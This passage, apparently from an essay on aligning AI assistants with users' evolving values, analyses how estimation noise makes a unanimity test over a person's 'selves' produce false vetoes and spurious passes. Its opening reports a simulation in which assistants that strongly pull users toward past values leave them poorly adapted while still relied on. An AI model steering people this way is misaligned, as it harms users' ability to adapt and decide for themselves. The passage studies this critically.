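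After a large, sudden change in circumstances, users recovered quickly if their assistants influenced them weakly, while those who were strongly influenced remained poorly adapted to the change and kept using their assistants. Assistants that updated their model of the user faster did less harm.

The study involved no real users, and nobody knows how strongly actual assistants pull people back towards their past values. The model also assumes that some set of values suits the circumstances best, and treats distance from it as a loss. A designer who doubts that assumption could still accept that neither an assistant's accuracy nor a person's loyalty to it shows what the person would have come to want without it, because an assistant that holds someone back may still match that person very well.

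### How small errors become vetoes

Even if a company solved all these problems and had unbiased estimates of how much each self would gain from a policy compared with inaction, the estimates would still contain random error. The unanimity test is unusually sensitive to this error because one negative estimate is enough to reject the policy.

Let the policy truly benefit each of $n$ selves by $g$, and let each estimate have an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The chance that at least one estimate comes out negative is

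$$P(\text{false veto}) = 1 - \big[\Phi(g/\sigma)\big]^n$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. The table shows the result for errors of different sizes.

| Number of selves | Error as large as the gain | Error half the gain | Error a third of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |

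Every self benefits in every cell, so all of these vetoes are mistakes. Halving the error normally takes four times as much data.

Errors of this size are realistic. In a trial of 2,028 people, Kirk and colleagues report an interval for emotional health that implies an error of about 0.025 standard deviations. If a company divided a trial of that size among ten kinds of self, each estimate would have an error of about 0.08. A policy that truly improved every self's emotional health by 0.08 would fail the test about four times in five.

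Indifferent selves should count as agreeing, but they cause even more trouble. When a self's true gain is zero, random error makes the estimated gain negative half the time. With five indifferent selves and independent errors, at least one would appear to object, and so block the policy, 97% of the time. Most people's selves are probably indifferent to most of what an assistant does.

The company could instead accept a veto only when the data clearly showed a loss, for example when the estimate fell below zero by more than 1.64 times its error. With ten selves and an error as large as the gain, false vetoes would fall from 82% to about 4%. But if the policy harmed one self by as much as the error, the company would detect the harm only about a quarter of the time, compared with 84% under the original rule. Requiring clear proof of harm therefore gives up much of the protection that unanimity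 offered, and it lets a company avoid vetoes by collecting little data.

Noise can also cause bad policies to pass, especially if a system searches for ones that do. If 20 policies each harm one self by an amount as large as the error and greatly benefit all the others, each has a 16% chance of passing under the original rule. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 97%, and a system that maximised the estimated scores could well choose a policy that passed this way.

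The calculation assumes independent errors, but errors in the estimates for one person's selves would probably be correlated. If they were identical, ten selves would produce no more false vetoes than one. But errors are most correlated when they come from a shared flaw in the method, and more data doesn't remove that kind of error. For example, a company that surveyed ten thousand working cooks would get a very precise estimate that still left out everyone who had quit.
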